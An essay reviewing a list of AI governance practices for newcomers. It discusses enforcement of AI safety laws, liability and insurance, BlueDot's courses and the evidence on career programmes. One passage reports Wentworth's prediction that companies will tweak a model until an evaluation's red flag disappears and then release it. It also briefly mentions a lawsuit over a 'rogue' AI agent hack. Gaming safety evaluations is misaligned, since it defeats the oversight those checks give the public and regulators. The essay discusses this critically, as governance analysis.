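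Jones concludes that the office almost never uses its powers. The ratio is a rough measure, because a company can suffer a breach without breaking the law, and fining companies that admit to breaches might discourage others from admitting theirs. Still, a company deciding how much to spend on security would have little reason to fear a fine.

The same question now arises for AI laws. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, said that OpenAI may have broken California's SB 53 by releasing models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Such a complaint achieves little unless an official acts on it.

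California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did act on the Hugging Face attack, even though it was too small to fall under the reporting law. He opened an investigation in September and had subpoenaed OpenAI by early October, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The state sued in November, within four months of the attack. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports Bonta's claim that OpenAI's poor security made the attack "entirely foreseeable".

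Australia is designing a new AI regulator, which could penalise companies for breaching safety obligations, refusing independent checks or failing to notify the government quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks and leave enforcement to the regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends a similar separation for Britain, with the safety institute staying technical.

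Both bodies would need skilled staff. Jones warned that governments would struggle to hire them because AI companies pay far more and offer better conditions. The head of the Australian Computer Society asked about the new plan, "Where are those people?"

### Adapting society

Societal adaptation means preparing for AI systems that somebody will eventually misuse. Jones presents it as a complement to controls on AI, since those controls can delay the spread of a dangerous ability while people strengthen their defences. His example is better cyber security for power grids, hospitals and food supplies. Australia had to do similar work in October 2026, when it took several government websites offline and urgently patched them after researchers used AI to find flaws in a widely used programming language.

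Taxes could help people adapt to economic change. Under a windfall clause, an AI company agrees in advance to share its profits if they become enormous, perhaps over 1% of the world's economic output. Jones thinks this would be much easier to agree on before the profits exist. He also suggests tax breaks for safety research, and levies to pay for harm that nobody can trace to a particular company.

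### The eleven missing introductions

Jones wanted each entry to end with a free, easy reading on how the practice applies to advanced AI. For eleven entries he couldn't find one:

- customer due diligence
- progressive delivery
- reporting channels
- shared reports
- the right to object
- open-source intelligence monitoring (using public information to check whether companies follow the rules)
- securing model environments
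- securing internal change management (making sure that only the right people can approve training or release)
- regulator design
- taxes other than windfall clauses and robot taxes
- a body to receive whistleblowers' reports

Three of these topics are now better covered. On regulator design, Jones could only recommend a general book on regulation. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, has since published a free online textbook with a passage on national governance of frontier AI, including how well institutions fit the problem. The passage is a reasonable first reading, but someone designing a regulator would still need the general book for the details of enforcement.

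The guide by Ziosi and co-authors comes closest to covering reporting channels and shared reports. It is free, and a beginner can follow the argument from the chapter introductions alone. But it mainly covers what companies report to the government, while Jones's two entries cover reports from the public and what companies tell each other.

The other eight practices have no obvious candidate. For example, a beginner can learn a lot about model environments from the timeline of the Medicare breach, but not how to secure one. Some of these practices are routine elsewhere, such as due diligence at banks and gradual updates at software companies. For those, the missing part is an explanation of what would have to change for AI.

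### Liability and insurance

The list has no entry on liability, meaning who pays when an AI system causes harm, or on liability insurance. A reader pointed this out in a comment that Jones posted under the article in September 2024, and suggested making AI companies much more liable for harm to outsiders, requiring them to carry insurance, or both.

Leaving out liability is a significant omission because it works differently from most of the list. A licensing authority has to decide beforehand which precautions are good enough, whereas liability lets the developer choose them and makes it pay if they fail. This is useful when the developer understands the system better than any official does. Some proposals would impose strict liability for catastrophic risks, so that a developer would have to pay even if it had been careful.

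The main weakness is that a large enough disaster would bankrupt the company, and a company can't lose more than it has. Compulsory insurance would make more money available. It would also make risky behaviour expensive before anything went wrong, because an insurer that priced the risk correctly would charge a careless developer more. Correct pricing would be very hard, though, because there are no past AI catastrophes to learn from.

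Lawmakers have been arguing about liability ever since. SB 53 lost its liability provisions before it passed (Winshell, 2025, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*). California's lawsuit against OpenAI may now show how far developers are liable without such provisions. The state argues that a lack of safeguards led to the Hugging Face attack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Australia is considering a criminal "failure to prevent" offence for developers that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm.

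The reader wasn't sure where liability and insurance belonged. They suggested the entry on other taxes, since an accurate premium works much like a tax on risk, but found that odd. It would be better to widen that entry to cover financial incentives, including liability and insurance. Jones's proposed levy for untraceable harm would fit there too, because he modelled it partly on the UK scheme that compensates victims of uninsured drivers.

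## Does starting from concrete practices help newcomers find their bearings and choose work?

Jones set out his case for the article in its first footnote. Many people on BlueDot's courses wanted to contribute but didn't know where to start, and newcomers often went down unproductive paths. He predicted that newcomers who read his list would be more likely to contribute, because they would know of areas where they could, and would do so more productively, because the list would steer them towards concrete practices.

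The first prediction is easier to believe. BlueDot Impact says its own founders wanted to work on AI safety in 2021 but "couldn't find where to start". There are plenty of courses now, but people still struggle to say what they would do after one. BlueDot Impact's *Is the Frontier AI Governance course right for you?* (2026) reports that dozens of applicants in every round give their plan as "apply for fellowships". Someone who had read Jones could at least name a problem to work on during the fellowship. The second prediction is more doubtful, because it also requires newcomers to choose well among 25 entries.

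### What a beginner gets from the list

The list gives beginners terms they can search for and use with others. Jones uses the term "progressive delivery" for what is also called canary releasing, staged roll-outs or phased deployment. Bank staff often call customer due diligence "know your customer", though he notes that some people use that term for every part of it except the risk assessment. A software engineer or banker who reads these entries may find that they already know how to do part of AI governance.

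It also breaks broad goals, such as improving how companies release models, into projects small enough to start on. For progressive delivery, Jones suggests working out how fast companies should roll out different kinds of AI product, and how to choose a representative group of early users when a timed release may reach only some time zones. A beginner could make progress on either in a few weeks.

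The comparisons with other industries may be the most useful part for people in mid-career. In the entries on abuse monitoring and audit logging, Jones says that much of the valuable work is probably "identifying and copying what works well from other industries". His model for sharing reports of AI problems is the public register of software flaws kept by MITRE, an American non-profit, and his model for a shared register of suspicious users is Cifas, a British fraud database. A fraud investigator knows things about databases like Cifas that most AI researchers don't, such as what happens to people listed by mistake.

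People do make this kind of move. Milos Borenovic, whom BlueDot Impact interviewed, left financial technology and is now chief product officer at Lucid Computing. BlueDot Impact's *BlueDot Stories* (2025) features Daniel Reti and Luca Ambroz, two analysts who left Bank of America to found a company that helps insurers price AI risks. Insurance isn't on Jones's list, so a reader who treated the list as complete would have missed their idea.

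### What the reader still has to work out

A beginner can't tell from Jones's alphabetical list where to spend the next six months, though any ranking would depend on which risks the reader fears most. BlueDot interviewed more than 50 experts before overhauling its courses, and their suggestions ranged from centralised government control of AI training to fully decentralised training with stronger defences across society (BlueDot Impact, 2025). Those worried about bad actors leaned towards centralised control and would rank licensing near the top, while those worried about concentrated power leaned towards decentralisation and would rank it near the bottom.

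Jones could still have sorted the practices by purpose. BlueDot's announcement divides AI safety measures into five layers: preventing the training of dangerous models, detecting dangerous abilities, constraining what models do, withstanding harm and adapting to a changed society. A reader who sorted Jones's entries this way would see that licensing can stop someone from building a dangerous model, while an evaluation can only show that a model is dangerous.

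The missing organisation names are harder to work around, because a beginner who likes an entry can't tell whether fifty people are working on it or nobody is. Jones had good reasons to remove the names, and one of the few he kept is already out of date, because the UK's AI Safety Institute has become the AI Security Institute. But he could have marked the areas where he struggled to find people working, without naming anyone. That would have pointed readers to possible gaps and prompted them to ask why the gaps were there.

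The article also says little about politics or about which step is the bottleneck. *What I Would Do If I Were Working On AI Governance* (Wentworth, 2023), published eight months before Jones's article, makes an argument that counts against choosing work from a list of practices at all. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher who doesn't work on governance, had the impression that most people in the field weren't addressing any important bottleneck. For ambitious legislation, he thinks the main bottleneck is designing the law, which means working out who in government has to do what, what wording will make them do it, and how regulators and companies will behave once the incentives change. He doesn't expect choosing a goal, such as licensing or a moratorium, to be a major bottleneck.

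His example is a US rule on energy ratings for portable air conditioners. Makers of single-hose models complained that the proposed tests would ruin their sales. The final rule gave 80% of the weight to a test in which the air outside was only 3°F warmer than the air inside, which made single-hose models look much more efficient than they would on a hot day. The government had chosen the practice, efficiency ratings, but the weighting formula removed much of its benefit.

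Wentworth also expects evaluations to achieve little by themselves. He predicts that if a test raises a red flag, the company will hold some meetings, adjust the model until the flag goes away and release it anyway. He would start with legal liability, so that companies lose money when their products cause damage. A newcomer who picked "evaluations" from Jones's list could therefore build an excellent test that didn't affect any company's decisions.

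California's SB 53 supports Wentworth's point about legal design. Lawmakers had settled on incident reporting, but a narrow definition seems to have excluded the Hugging Face attack. Jones covers legislation and regulator design, but only under one heading, "policy implementation", towards the end of the article. A beginner could easily mistake this for one more option, when most of the other practices need it. Still, nobody can draft a good law requiring safety cases without understanding what a safety case is, so the list is reasonable preparation for the work Wentworth wants done.

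It may give a skewed picture of whom the field needs, though. Most of Jones's tasks are research or design. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, a notice for a 2026 event, calls generalists such as programme managers, operators and founders the biggest shortage. It says research jobs attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other jobs often attract only a few. This is about AI safety as a whole, and governance may differ. But someone good at running organisations would find few entries that obviously need them. The best fit is probably the proposed body to receive whistleblowers' reports, which would need setting up and managing.

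Newcomers can also start by learning who does what. An idea for a rule typically passes from researchers to think tanks, which write recommendations, then to advocates, legislators, and the agencies and standards bodies that fill in the details. Inside a company, compliance staff turn the rule into procedures and managers change how engineers work. Auditors or inspectors check the result. This approach shows newcomers whose decisions they would be trying to influence, but it doesn't tell them what the rule should be. Jones had the same complaint about earlier overviews.

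The two approaches work well together, because a newcomer can pick a practice and then find where in the chain it is stuck. California's legislature has already passed incident reporting, so definitions and enforcement now matter most there. Jones was still asking for somebody to write basic guidance on progressive delivery.

### BlueDot's 2026 course

BlueDot Impact now teaches the subject in a very different order. Its *Frontier AI Governance* describes a course of about 40 hours, taken over six days or six weeks. Each of the six units has four to five hours of reading and exercises, followed by a two-hour discussion.

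The first unit covers the current situation, including how to judge claims about what AI can do, and the second covers who has power. BlueDot Impact's *Power, Windows, and Dependencies* starts from the Hugging Face attack and asks whether OpenAI had a duty to report it to anyone, and which institutions could respond. It distinguishes legal authority to act from having the people, access and technical capacity to do so, and warns that most institutions have only one of the two. This is a useful test for Jones's entry on licensing, since passing a licensing law doesn't give the regulator staff who can judge a training run.

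Competing proposals come third. BlueDot Impact's *Visions of Victory* has participants compare nine broad strategies by how much control governments have and how centralised development is. Participants also read *AI Governance at the Frontier*, in which CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, examines the assumptions behind five American proposals. CSET asks which risks matter, who should oversee them, who else gets a role, and whether the proposed mechanism would work.

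In BlueDot Impact's *Face off*, participants compare a moratorium on frontier AI development with continued progress under verified safety conditions. They trace how each plan would lead to a good outcome, then look for the condition that would be hardest to meet and the failure that would matter most. The main papers on compute governance and auditing are optional reading. A participant might therefore finish with a considered view on a moratorium but only a vague idea of how a chip could help verify one, which Jones's article would explain in ten minutes.

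The fourth unit covers very rapid AI progress and concentrated power, and the fifth covers contested questions, such as how to handle open-weight models as they become more capable. The sixth, BlueDot Impact's *Finding Your Leverage Point*, ends with a written personal plan.

In its 2025 announcement, BlueDot wrote that it overhauled its courses because OpenAI's o3 model, unveiled in December 2024, showed that the pace of progress had shifted, and BlueDot then judged the courses not comprehensive enough for what was coming. The announcement doesn't explain why BlueDot teaches strategies before individual measures.

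The course is also meant for a different audience. Jones wrote for people who hadn't yet started engaging with the subject. BlueDot no longer requires an earlier course, but it recommends some familiarity with AI's capabilities and risks. In April 2026 it was rejecting about 75% of applicants and wanted people who had already started engaging with the subject.

BlueDot Impact's *About this blog* generally advises newcomers to start from a problem they want to solve rather than from the jobs that are open. Jones starts from practices, which are proposed solutions. One risk is that someone who starts with watermarks will look for uses for them and might overlook other solutions, such as having banks stop trusting voices on the phone to prevent voice-cloning fraud. Jones's entries usually describe the problem, so a careful reader can begin there and treat the practice as one possible answer.

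### A bank analyst makes a plan

BlueDot Impact's planning exercise covers what the list leaves out. It asks participants to spend about an hour writing down what they believe, what needs doing and what they should do themselves. They name two or three uncertainties that would change their minds if resolved, and three to five things that ought to happen. For each of those things, they ask whether anyone is doing it well and what the main bottleneck is. They also list their skills, contacts, free hours and ability to take financial risks. Some questions are meant to stop people hedging, such as what they would do if they could work on only one thing for six months. The plan ends with an action for the next 30 days and a path for the next six months. Other people then try to find the strongest argument against it.

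Suppose a compliance analyst at a British bank reads Jones's list and stops at customer due diligence, which is her job. The entry has no introductory reading, so she has to narrow the subject herself. An AI company would identify and verify a business much as her bank does, but it would have to assess the risk differently. She decides to write a two-page procedure for one case, in which a business that says it tests clients' security asks an AI company for access to a model's hacking abilities. The procedure would set out what evidence the business must provide, which answers should lead to a refusal and when to call the police. To test it, she would invent ten applicants and see whether two colleagues reached the same decisions.

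Then she asks the course's questions about it, including whether anyone is already doing this well. She can't learn this from the list, so she has to read AI companies' access policies and ask the people who apply them. If several companies have decent procedures, comparing them would be more useful than writing another draft. If none does, she needs to know whether they have overlooked the problem or tried to solve it and given up.

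The question about bottlenecks could change the project more. BlueDot's suggested answers include talent, funding, the lack of a solution, political will and technical knowledge. Banks check their customers because the law requires it, and an AI company that asks awkward questions may lose business to one that doesn't. If that competition is the obstacle, a better form won't help much. She would do more good by drawing on her knowledge of bank compliance to write a short paper for officials on what a legal duty to check customers might say and what it would cost. This is close to the design work that Wentworth considers most valuable. If the obstacle is that nobody knows how to recognise a genuine security tester, the form is still worth writing.

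As for fit, she knows how people disguise who owns a company, and which checks generate paperwork without catching anyone. She doesn't know how security testers work, so she needs a partner who does. She has five hours a week and can't give up her salary. Before she starts, she should find out whether her employer would object to her publishing anything based on its procedures.

In the next 30 days she could write the first draft and show it to a security tester, a civil servant and someone who handles access requests at an AI company. Over six months she could test the procedure, publish it or turn it into the policy paper, and then decide whether to look for a job in the field. A critic would probably point out that an applicant who fails her checks can download an open-weight model instead. She would then have to limit the project to abilities that only hosted models have, or pick something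 else. Jones's list gave her a starting point she might never have thought of, but it wouldn't have led her to most of these questions.

### What the evidence shows

No published study tests Jones's two predictions. He expanded his original list because governance professionals praised it, but they are poor judges of what confuses a beginner.

The nearest evidence is about courses, and it is weak. BlueDot's 2025 announcement said that around 1,000 of its roughly 5,000 graduates worked in "high-impact jobs". A follow-up of an earlier alignment course, which made 342 offers in 2022, shows why such a figure can overstate a course's effect. The organisers counted 18 people who were already working on AI safety when they were accepted, and 123 who were doing so roughly full-time later. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had already wanted to enter the field. The other 20 had shown no interest in such a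 career when they applied, and the organisers believed that most of them wouldn't have entered it without the course. The course may have helped many people move faster, but the organisers could credit it, on their own judgement, with changing the direction of at most about 6% of those accepted.

BlueDot now also says that 25% of its graduates land impactful roles within six months. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, evaluation specialist Thomas-Walters (2026) points out that BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role, say how many graduates it counted or explain its method. She looked at 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. A course that selects people who intend to act within six months especially needs such a comparison, because many of them would have acted anyway. She suggests comparing people who only just got in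 with those who only just missed out. A commenter replied that Coefficient Giving, a large funder, has investigated one of the programmes in detail, but it has not published the results.

Education research gives some indirect support for Jones's focus on concrete practices. Experiments in subjects such as algebra have often found that beginners learn more from studying worked solutions than from attempting the same problems unaided, though the advantage shrinks as they gain experience. But most of Jones's entries describe a measure and suggest tasks without showing how someone carried out a task. Adding a short example of a finished project would bring them closer to what those experiments tested. Other studies have found that a brief overview before detailed material can help people understand and remember it, which is a reason to explain how the practices fit together before listing them.

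BlueDot could test the first half of Jones's case with a simple experiment. It could give the article to a random half of its next participants before they write their plans, ask someone who doesn't know who received it to rate how specific the plans are, and check six months later who has done what they planned.
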